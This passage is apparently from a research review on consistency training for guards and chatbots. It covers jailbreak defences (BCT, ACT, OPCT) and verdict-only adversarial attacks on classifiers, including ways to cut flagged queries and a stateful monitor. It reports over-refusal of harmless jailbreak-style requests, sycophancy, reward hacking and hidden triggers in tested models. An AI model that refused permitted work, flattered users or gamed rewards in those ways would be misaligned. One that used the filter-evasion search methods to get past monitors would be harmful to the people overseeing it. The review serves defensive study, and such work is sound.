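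Uppaal and colleagues wrote three versions of each task, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and tried to keep the level of detail the same. They count a model as safe on a task only if it answers all three versions safely. Models with similar average safety could differ substantially on this measure. For example, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions of a task more often. This kind of scoring would also suit guards. A guard would pass only if it flagged every wording of the harmful request and accepted every wording of its harmless counterpart, so a guard that flagged everything or accepted everything would fail.

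### Guards trained on rewordings and contrasts

*HaloGuard 1.0* combines both kinds of training data. Its developers apply the same disguises, including role-play, claims of authority, unusual formatting and encodings, to both the harmful and the harmless side of each pair. The disguises should teach the guard to disregard presentation, and the pairs should teach it to judge by purpose. About 231,000 records in the source data belong to a pair.

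Harmful and harmless prompts need the same treatment, as an early version of the guard shows. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless counterparts too removed this association. Rewording only harmful prompts could similarly teach a guard to treat certain styles of English as a sign of harm.

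The developers also kept each prompt in the same set as its counterpart, disguises and translations when they split the data for training and testing. This makes their internal test harder than the antonym test by Chen and colleagues, whose edits came from the same database used in training. On seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards tested.

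That is a good result for a small model, and it suggests that a guard trained on contrasts can still cope with disguises. But the developers changed many things at once, including the policy, the languages and the amount of data, and the benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the pairs. They also don't show how often the guard judged both halves of a pair correctly. When the developers reviewed the guard's failures against their own policy, they concluded that most of the apparently missed harms were labelling errors in the benchmarks. If they are right, the guard is better than its scores indicate, and the correct verdict near the boundary depends on whose policy the evaluator uses.

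*Safety for Whom?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of contrasting pairs, though it studies a chatbot's own refusals rather than a separate guard. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrong refusals of the harmless prompts, while the model kept refusing most of the harmful ones. The pairs probably caused the improvement, since it occurred both with and without another component of the training.

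Contrasting pairs still cover only the differences that a developer thinks to include. HaloGuard's harmless prompts take one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, journalism or law, so a guard might learn to classify prompts as harmless because of their angle, regardless of what they request. Adding educational and research pretexts to harmful prompts too should make this less likely. A direct test would give the guard harmful and harmless requests that share a legitimate angle absent from training.

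## Experiments on language models trained for consistency

A chatbot may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but answer it inside a story or role-play. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by training the chatbot itself rather than adding a separate guard. The main methods treat the answer to the plain request as correct and train the chatbot to give the same answer to the disguised version. By contrast, guard training that averages the scores of several wordings can drift towards "safe".

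### Copying the answer to the plain request

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, and four smaller open models from Google's Gemma family. Both methods pair a plain prompt, which makes a harmful request directly, with a wrapped prompt, which surrounds the same request with a jailbreak. A jailbreak is text meant to get the model past its refusals, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests.

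The first method works on outputs and is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It has three steps:

1. The model, as it stands, answers the plain prompt.
2. The developer attaches that answer to the wrapped prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to produce that answer, token by token, when it receives the wrapped prompt.

Because the model writes its own targets, a developer who changes the refusal policy can generate new ones instead of rewriting an old dataset.

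The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer leaves a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT trains the model to have the same activations on the wrapped prompt as on the plain one. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − sg[h(θ₀, t, l, plain)]‖²

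where h is the list of activations, θ the weights during training and θ₀ the weights before it. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the second term as a fixed target. Suppose the activations at one position are (1.0, 0) for the plain prompt and (0.4, 0.3) for the wrapped one. The squared distance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and training can reduce it only by moving the second pair towards the first.

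The two prompts have different lengths, so Irpan and colleagues compared activations only over the tokens that both prompts end with. There may be very few of these tokens if the jailbreak comes after the request, but ACT still reduced the success of such jailbreaks.

They first tested the idea without training, using questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. When they replaced a small Gemma model's activations with those recorded on the same question without the suggestion, the model resisted the suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

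### Attacks stopped and harmless requests refused

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. They tested the models on new harmful requests, using familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and on 191 harmless requests that look harmful. The table averages two test sets of each kind.

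| Model | Attacks that succeed: untrained | After ACT | After BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 19% | 9% | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 19% | 10% | 84% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 58% | 27% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 48% | 15% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 38% | 6% | 94% | 88% | 76% |

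BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT on every model. On the harder-to-excuse requests in ClearHarm, one of the two harmful sets, BCT cut attack success against Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. It also reduced helpfulness by two to five points for the Gemma models and by eighteen points for Gemini.

Most of Gemini's loss came from WildJailbreak, a set of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Gemini answered 98 percent of them before BCT and 73 percent afterwards. An invariant model would ignore the style and answer the request. But every target in the training data was a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Gemini seems to have partly learned this shortcut, much as HaloGuard's early version learned to flag non-Latin script. Testing Gemini on the same requests without the jailbreak style would show how much it relies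 on the shortcut.

Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent this. They chose each model's training settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness. With some other settings, Gemini wrongly refused fewer requests, but its safety improved less. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help. Ordinary users would get fewer refusals than the table suggests, since few of their requests look like jailbreaks.

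The two methods also change the model in different ways. During BCT on a Gemma model, the activations for plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart while the answers became more alike. A model can therefore learn to give two prompts the same answer while representing them differently, so it may still have the information it would need to treat them differently.

### Training on the model's own attempts

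BCT shows the model a finished refusal and asks it to imitate the text. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches the surface form of the training examples and generalises poorly. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then reads the plain prompt and rates each token of that answer. The rating for the token yₜ is

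δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log p_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, plain prompt)

and training pushes the average down. Suppose the student opens its answer with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher, looking at the plain request, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, then δ = log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 4.1, and training makes that opening less likely. If the student had opened with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.3, and the teacher put it at 0.9, δ would be about −1.1, and training would make it more likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, this quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

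Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests with role-play jailbreaks. Both BCT and OPCT stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks. To find differences between the methods, Han and colleagues built an adaptive attacker, a small language model trained against each defended model in turn. The attacker wrote a jailbreak, received the reply and a score for how harmful the reply was, and tried again. In the final test, it had 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests that it had not trained on.

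| Model | Training | Requests the attacker got answered | Science questions right (GPQA) | Maths problems right (MATH-500) | Formatting instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| | BCT | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| | OPCT | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| | BCT | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| | OPCT | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
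| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
| | BCT | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| | OPCT | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

The paper reports its main figure for BCT inconsistently. The abstract gives 87 percent as the defence's success rate, but the introduction gives it as the attacker's. The results show that the figure is the defence's success rate. BCT held on 83, 88 and 100 percent of requests for the three models, an average of 90 percent. No combination of the published results gives exactly 87 percent, and the rates in the main text differ slightly from those in the appendix, but neither set is close to an 87 percent failure rate.

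OPCT defended against this attacker much better than BCT did. On the two Qwen models combined, the attacker got 24 answers out of 166 after BCT and one after OPCT. BCT's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence for the method, because training left the model close to the trivial solution of being consistent by being useless. The model could hardly answer anything, and it got 4 percent of the science questions right, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

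"Minimal" capability loss is also generous to OPCT. Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on maths and 19 on science.

The jailbreak-trained models' refusal rate on harmless requests is harder to establish. Han and colleagues assert that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more of these requests than OPCT did, but they publish no rate for either method. They do measure over-refusal in models trained for a different task, mentioning relevant safety facts. After OPCT on that task, a score for avoiding bare refusals of harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 in a Llama model and did not fall in the other two models. That training used different data, so the result doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The instruction-following scores are weak evidence of over-refusal. Qwen3-4B kept its maths ability after OPCT, but its score for following formatting instructions fell by 16 points. Refusing harmless instructions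 would produce that pattern, but so would getting worse at formatting.

### Why the direction of copying matters

Suppose a model answers a harmful request 10 percent of the time in plain words and 90 percent of the time in a role-play. Requiring the two rates to agree does not determine which one should change. Training that penalises the squared gap between them moves both equally, so they meet at 50 percent and the model answers the plain request more often than before. BCT, ACT and OPCT instead hold the plain answer fixed and lower the role-play rate towards 10 percent.

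The training also pairs each wrapped prompt with one plain request and never compares two plain requests with each other. No chain of pairs with equal verdicts links "Explain how to solve equations like those in exercise 4" to "Solve the equation in exercise 4", so the proof that a chain forces an error does not apply. When the model refuses every plain request in the data, the training resembles the "refuse if any" rule, which can extend refusals to other prompts but never acceptances.

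This protection depends on two assumptions. The model must judge the plain request correctly, and the added text must be irrelevant to the policy. Consider a homework assistant whose policy lets teachers have answers and forbids any help during an exam:

| Plain request | Added text | What copying teaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solve exercise 4", refused | A role-play | Refuse | Correct |
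| "Solve exercise 4", refused | Proof that the user is the teacher | Refuse | Wrong refusal |
| "Explain the method", answered | A role-play | Answer | Correct |
| "Explain the method", answered | "I'm sitting the exam now" | Answer | Wrong acceptance |
| "Solve exercise 4", wrongly answered | A role-play | Answer | Wrong acceptance |

Only the last two rows help an attacker. Irpan and colleagues exclude both by discarding every plain request that the model answers. They say that without such a filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. However, the filter does not repair the model's existing mistakes, because it removes from the training data any harmful request that the model already answers when asked plainly.

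The obvious fix for over-refusal is to add harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers to the training data and train the model to answer them as helpfully as it answers the plain versions. This brings back the problem in the fourth row, because it teaches the model that surrounding text never makes an acceptable request unacceptable. That is usually true, but an attacker would look for exceptions, such as an ordinary chemistry question followed by a stated intention to hurt someone. The developer can avoid this by checking that each wrapper leaves the correct verdict unchanged, but that check requires a judgement about the policy, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

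Published examples show how easily that judgement can be disputed. In one from Han and colleagues, the plain prompt asks for a phishing script, and the wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim and tries to trick them. They count refusal as the right answer, but a policy that allows crime fiction could allow the scene and still forbid a working script. In an example from Africa and Mani's training on financial questions, the plain prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The training teaches the model to ignore that addition, although a user's appetite for risk usually matters to financial advice.

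In their safety-fact task, Han and colleagues instead give the extra text to the teacher. The teacher sees a warning, for instance that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student sees only a request for a snack recipe. OPCT trains the student to answer as if it had read the warning. The objective is the same as before, so whether the model learns to disregard context or to supply it depends only on which reference prompt the developer chooses.

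### When the copied answer is already wrong

Africa and Mani tested what consistency training does to models that misbehave from the start. They fine-tuned seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 deliberately misaligned versions with one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.
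- Spurious correlations, such as rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions "ambiance".
- Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The other five had the misaligned model generate its own training labels, for example by keeping the answer it was most confident in, keeping answers that agreed across formats, or revising its first draft. Selecting among a model's own outputs is common practice, and Africa and Mani cite its use in training Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5.

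| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it, all methods | Average change after BCT | Average change after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods generally reduced sycophancy. Their models usually answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so copying those answers helped. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to these plain prompts, so copying spread the sycophancy. Their result is an experimental example of the case in the last row of the homework table.

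The amplification mostly disappeared in models that had already been trained to follow instructions. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the Llama base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in their instruction-tuned counterparts. A developer who trains for consistency late, on a well-behaved chatbot, therefore runs less risk of amplification than one who does it early.

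Africa and Mani also prove when selecting answers by score should increase the risk of misalignment. Suppose a model draws k answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score S, and let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk grows or stays level as k increases. If η never rises, selection reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose half of all answers score high, and 30 percent of those are misaligned, compared with 10 percent of the low-scoring half. A random answer is then misaligned 20 percent of the time. With three draws, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the kept answer is misaligned 7/8 × 30 + 1/8 × 10 = 27.5 percent of the time.

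In the experiments, η was nearly flat. In one reward-hacking model, misalignment stayed between 47 and 56 percent from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest. Drawing a single answer, with no selection, suppressed reward hacking about as well as drawing many. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from training on the model's own text, which differs in style and content from its original output distribution, rather than from choosing among answers. Sycophancy is a partial exception. Training on a single unselected answer left it almost unchanged (−0.7 points), but keeping the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8.

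They attribute the split between faults to sycophancy being more stable. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. By one measure, the labels written by a small and a large model differed about ten times more for reward hacking. The explanation is plausible, but with only four faults, many other differences between them could account for the pattern. In exploratory runs on the largest models, reward hacking rose instead of falling.

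The result most relevant to safety boundaries comes from StrongREJECT, a test that scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. The misaligned models' average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, since almost any further fine-tuning might make a model refuse less often. Whatever the cause, developers can infer little about a model's safety after such training from a test it passed beforehand.

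Africa and Mani compared how often a fault appeared before and after training. Their results show that training can reinforce a wrong answer across rewordings and prompts of the same kind. They did not test boundary-walking, in which a series of requests leads from allowed to forbidden, so it remains unknown whether acceptance gradually spreads from a harmless request to a similar harmful one.

### How far a wrong label could travel

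BCT, ACT and OPCT take their targets from a frozen copy of the original model. If that copy answers a plain request wrongly, the mistake can carry over to the wrapped versions of that request in the training data. The procedure does not then create new versions from those wrapped ones, but the model may generalise the mistake further on its own.

Repeated training would remove this limit. In the earlier example of eleven graded requests, a correct model answers requests 0 to 5 and refuses 6 to 10. A developer might treat each request as a harmless rewording of the one below it, train the model to treat each request as it treated the one below, and use the trained model's answers to set the next round's targets. The model would learn to answer request 6 in the first round and request 7 in the second. After five rounds it would answer everything, although it made no errors at the start. If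 the developer copied answers downwards instead, the model would refuse everything after six rounds.

Carlini's attack on image classifiers worked similarly, with planted pictures as the intermediate steps. None of the experiments on language models here repeats the copying along such a chain, so the example is a warning about a possible training pipeline, not a known one. A developer can guard against this by taking every round's targets from the same trusted model and by checking new pairs against the policy instead of the previous round. Both safeguards would also hinder an attacker who could insert pairs into the data.

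### Other layers and other threats

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended these methods to match the activations inside the model's feed-forward blocks and the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. They also applied consistency training to four new problems, some of which show what happens when a model learns to ignore too much.

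In one, the prompt begins with innocuous biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure. Given 32 facts about a harmful figure, a Gemma model without BCT took on that identity 93 percent of the time, and its average score for benign answers was 11 out of 100. BCT on facts about Hitler alone reduced adoption to zero for all 44 figures tested, and training on Gandhi worked equally well. The model had learned not to adopt any identity from biographical context, whether the figure was a dictator or a physicist. This invariance is correct for an assistant that should always give its own name, but it could be a fault in one that schools use to stage conversations with Marie Curie.

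The feed-forward method also reduced the adoption of harmful identities to zero, but it lowered the answer score for harmless figures from 90 to 60. The attention method kept more of the distinction between harmful and harmless figures. It only halved adoption, but the answer score for harmless figures was 98.

A second problem is that the activations ACT tries to match are sometimes already identical. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the request are the same whether or not those words follow. ACT therefore had no useful signal, and in one Gemma model the extra compliance caused by prefilling rose from 36 to 80 percentage points after training. A version of BCT, which acts on the reply itself, reduced this extra compliance to zero in both models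 tested.

For the third problem, Gautam and colleagues rejected a Gemma model's answers for twenty turns in a row, until its replies resembled distress. BCT trained the model to respond as calmly as it would to the original question alone, and highly distressed replies at the last turn fell to zero. The training also affected how the model handled biographical facts in a prompt. When the facts followed the question, the average score for benign answers dropped from 77.8 to 48.0. Ordinary instruction training also lowered this score by about ten points, so BCT accounts for perhaps twenty of the thirty points lost. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay cooperative under pushback and generalised this to cooperating with role-play. When the same facts came before the question, the score improved from 52.6 to 62.5, so testing only one position would have been misleading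 about the other.

The paper contradicts itself on whether this training also weakened refusals of harmful requests. The main text reports that attack success rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would be a large improvement. The appendix is more credible because it also reports the number of requests and a control model's refusal rate of 0.65. Gautam and colleagues repeat the main text's claim of harm in a summary for a general audience, but that claim probably comes from a mislabelled column. The appendix has better evidence of harm from the three internal methods, which lowered the refusal rate from 0.49 to between 0.34 and 0.39.

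The fourth problem was a hidden trigger. Some developers train a model on harmful data under a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model behaves badly only when the prompt is present. Anyone who restores the prompt, or something like it, can bring the behaviour back. BCT trained the model to respond to inputs containing the prompt as it did without it. Misalignment under the restored prompt fell to near zero, and it also fell under paraphrases of the trigger and indirect references to it. Both assumptions behind copying held in this case, since the model's behaviour without the prompt was good and the trigger was no reason to change it.

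### Consistency as a training goal

Pres and colleagues argue that a developer who responded to these failures by training only on individual prompts with approved answers would miss faults that no single answer reveals. A sycophantic reply can look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when the same model gives a different reply to a user with a different opinion. They add that developers have nearly run out of public text, and that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the correct one. Consistency training could also make models easier to audit, since testing one wording of a prompt would give better evidence about how the model responds to others.

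They do not ask for perfect consistency. They warn that the requirement risks trivial solutions and may harm performance on tasks that need sensitivity to context, and they regard the size of that harm as an open question. They suggest penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, as an alternative to training on ordinary objectives at the same time. Either method might have prevented the collapse of gpt-oss-20b under BCT, but it would not correct a model that was already sycophantic.

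A consistency rule in their framework has the form "if relation R holds between the inputs, relation S must hold between the outputs", so it can also require answers to differ. For facts, R might be that two statements contradict each other, and S that the model does not call both true. For a safety policy, R could be that two requests are similar but the policy allows only one of them, and S that the model answers that one and refuses the other. Training on such pairs alongside disguised requests would penalise a model for ignoring a decisive detail, as balanced training on synonyms and antonyms did for smaller text classifiers.

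Someone must still determine which relation holds for each pair. Pres and colleagues propose using language models to do this at scale. However, the judge that screened paraphrases in the guard experiments made most of its mistakes on near misses, and two requests on opposite sides of a policy line are often near misses.

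## Experiments on attackers who see only the verdict

An outsider who attacks a deployed classifier usually sees only its verdicts. The walk from a goose photograph to a terrier photograph required access to the classifier's internals, but a decision-based attack requires only sending inputs and reading the verdicts. Researchers developed these attacks on image classifiers, and some compared ordinary classifiers with robustly trained ones. These comparisons are the best available evidence on whether invariance makes an attacker's search easier.

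### Finding the boundary by halving

The attacker starts with two inputs that the classifier treats differently. Take a photograph that it labels correctly, a second picture to which it gives another label, and all the blends between them, numbered from 0 (the original) to 1 (the second picture). Suppose the label changes at 0.30. The attacker tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half must contain the change, and so on:

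| Query | Blend tested | Label | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | New | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Original | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | New | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | New | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | Original | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.2998 | Original | 0.2998 and 0.3008 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it 1,024-fold, to a width of just under 0.001, and twenty narrow it about a million-fold. If the label changes several times along the line, the bisection still finds one of the changes, but it may miss the one nearest the original.

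Bisection takes few queries, but it searches only the line between the original picture and one other picture. A blend 30 percent of the way along that line is visibly altered, and the attacker wants a misclassified picture that looks just like the original. Such a picture probably lies in some other direction.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack that used only the classifier's final label and worked on classifiers of large photographs. Their Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it more like the original. At each step it tries a small random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. It adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways moves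 keep the wrong label, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. In one run, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled the picture "Dalmatian".

On ResNet-50, the attack ended with changes about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the classifier, but it needed 1.2 million queries. One of the full-access attacks needed only 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations.

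Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cut the number of queries by learning from the failed moves too. Their attack first bisects to reach the boundary. It then tests many points, each a tiny step away in a random direction, and averages the directions after reversing those where the label is right. Suppose the wrongly labelled region lies to the north, and the attack tests the directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). It reverses the last two, so the average is (0, 0.8), which points due north. The attack steps that way and bisects back to the boundary, now closer to the original.

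For a ResNet trained on small colour photographs, the median distance from the original fell as follows when any wrong label would do:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

A distance of 0.56 corresponds to changing each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder. On large photographs, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries when any wrong label was acceptable, and 10.95 when the attacker needed a specific one.

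### Whether invariance helps the search

A steady boundary should help the attacker, who can then also learn something about nearby inputs from each verdict. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a related theoretical lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's boundary, a measure of how uncertain its position is. For example, an attacker who must identify one of 1,024 equally likely boundaries needs at least ten yes-or-no verdicts. If invariance training makes the boundary more predictable, it could reduce the number of queries needed.

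Erratic verdicts seem to hinder attackers only slightly, so developers who remove this kind of noise lose little protection. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested a defence that labels a picture by majority vote over random points around it, which makes verdicts near the boundary vary. HopSkipJumpAttack became slightly slower, and its bisection had to stop at a coarser precision. It still succeeded on 82 percent of handwritten digits within 2,000 queries, when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers can also reduce such noise by repeating each query. If each verdict were independently wrong 10 percent of the time, a ten-step bisection would get every step right only 35 percent of the time. Taking the majority of five answers at each step would raise that to 92 percent and require 50 queries.

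Moving the boundary further from the original matters much more. With the same limit of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11 percent of digits after 50,000 queries against an adversarially trained classifier. Against a classifier defended by distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, it succeeded on 86 percent after 1,000 queries and 99 percent after 50,000. Distillation stopped some earlier attacks by making the gradients vanish, but Brendel and colleagues found that their attack needed only slightly larger changes to fool a distilled digit classifier than an ordinary one.

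Other comparisons show smaller effects. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested the Boundary Attack on small colour photographs. The attack succeeded every time on an ordinary model, after an average of 14,720 queries, and 95 percent of the time on a robustly trained one, after an average of 19,928. These averages exclude failed attacks, and the number of queries varied widely from picture to picture. The robust model was not a strong test of robustness to direct search, because it had also been trained on altered pictures made for other networks, a method intended to stop attackers from reusing such pictures. The difference between the models was larger for a second attack, whose best variant succeeded 17 percent of the time on the robust model, while variants had reached 55 and 76 percent on the ordinary one.

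In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Square Attack used an average of 63 queries before adversarial training and 72 after, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Square Attack uses the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who see only the verdict.

Robustness claims can also be wrong. *RayS* (2020) introduced a faster verdict-only attack and ran it on five models that their developers had presented as robust. For one of them, the attack cut accuracy by 28 percent compared with a standard gradient-based test. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that its newer attack had a modestly higher success rate than the next-best method against an adversarially trained network.

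In these experiments, robustness training made the attacker's search harder or left it about the same. If a steadier boundary helped the attacker, the effect was too small to show. But the experiments measure only over-sensitivity. They count an attack as successful if the label changes within a set distance, which assumes that the original label is still correct there. Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits without sending any queries, and those digits show that the assumption can fail at a radius of 0.3. Against an adversarially trained classifier, an attacker may therefore do better by exploiting over-invariance without any search than by sending 50,000 queries to look for over-sensitivity.

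### The cost of flagged queries

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a filter for harmful content treats its users differently depending on what they send. An accepted picture attracts no attention, while a flagged one may lead to a suspended account. They propose measuring an attack by

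cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag.

In the bisection example, if the original is a forbidden picture, every blend that keeps its label is flagged, which happens for five of the ten blends. An attacker could instead start at the accepted end and approach the boundary in steps of 1/1,024, stopping at the first flag. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, the searcher can go up in large steps until the first egg breaks, then search the last gap in small steps.

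| Search | Total queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 10 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Steps of 1/32, then 1/1,024 | 36 | 2 | 56 | 2,036 |
| Steps of 1/1,024 | 717 | 1 | 727 | 1,717 |

The search with the fewest queries has the highest weighted total when each flag is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary query. It gets ten bits of information from five flags, while the slowest search gets the same ten bits from one.

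Published attacks also trigger many flags. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of them against a ResNet-50 and treated the original label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a set distance. OPT and Sign-OPT are two other verdict-only attacks.

| Attack | Distance measured by | Total queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
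| Boundary Attack | Overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Largest single change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

HopSkipJumpAttack gets most of its information by testing random directions at the boundary, where about half of the tests will always be flagged. OPT measures distances along lines, so it can use the one-egg method. The modified OPT needed 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack, but it made roughly 1.7 million unflagged queries, 352 times as many as the original OPT. On these figures, it is better than HopSkipJumpAttack only if one flag is worse for the attacker than about 6,000 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from social media platforms' published limits that the true ratio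 is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be better in practice.

The trade-off was better for RayS, whose modified version made roughly half as many flagged queries but two to three times as many queries in total. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, it produced 79 flags in 311 queries, compared with 172 flags in 225 queries for the original. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) treats the two approaches as extremes, since older attacks give a flagged query the same weight as any other and the modified ones give it infinite weight. It develops attacks for the weights in between.

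Debenedetti and colleagues count the flags an attack triggers, but they did not test whether robustness training changes that number. Over-invariance is the error that attackers can exploit with the fewest flags, because a filter that accepts a harmful picture for its resemblance to a harmless one never flags it.

### Monitoring for similar queries

Search attacks send long runs of nearly identical inputs, which stateful monitoring can treat as a warning sign. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of such a system: the classifier, a way to summarise each query, a store of past summaries, and a threshold above which two queries count as too similar.

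Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such monitor for these attacks. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers. The monitor computes the average distance from a new query to the 50 closest earlier queries from the same user, and raises an alarm if that average falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary training pictures, sent in random order, would cause an alarm. After an alarm, the system clears the user's history and can close the account.

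The Boundary Attack set off an average of 288 alarms for each success. The monitor needs 50 earlier queries before it can compare anything, so 14,720 queries could cause at most 288 alarms, and the monitor raised nearly every one. Attacks on the robustly trained model set off 391 alarms, again nearly the maximum. Robustness training and monitoring worked well together because a longer search gives the monitor more to detect.

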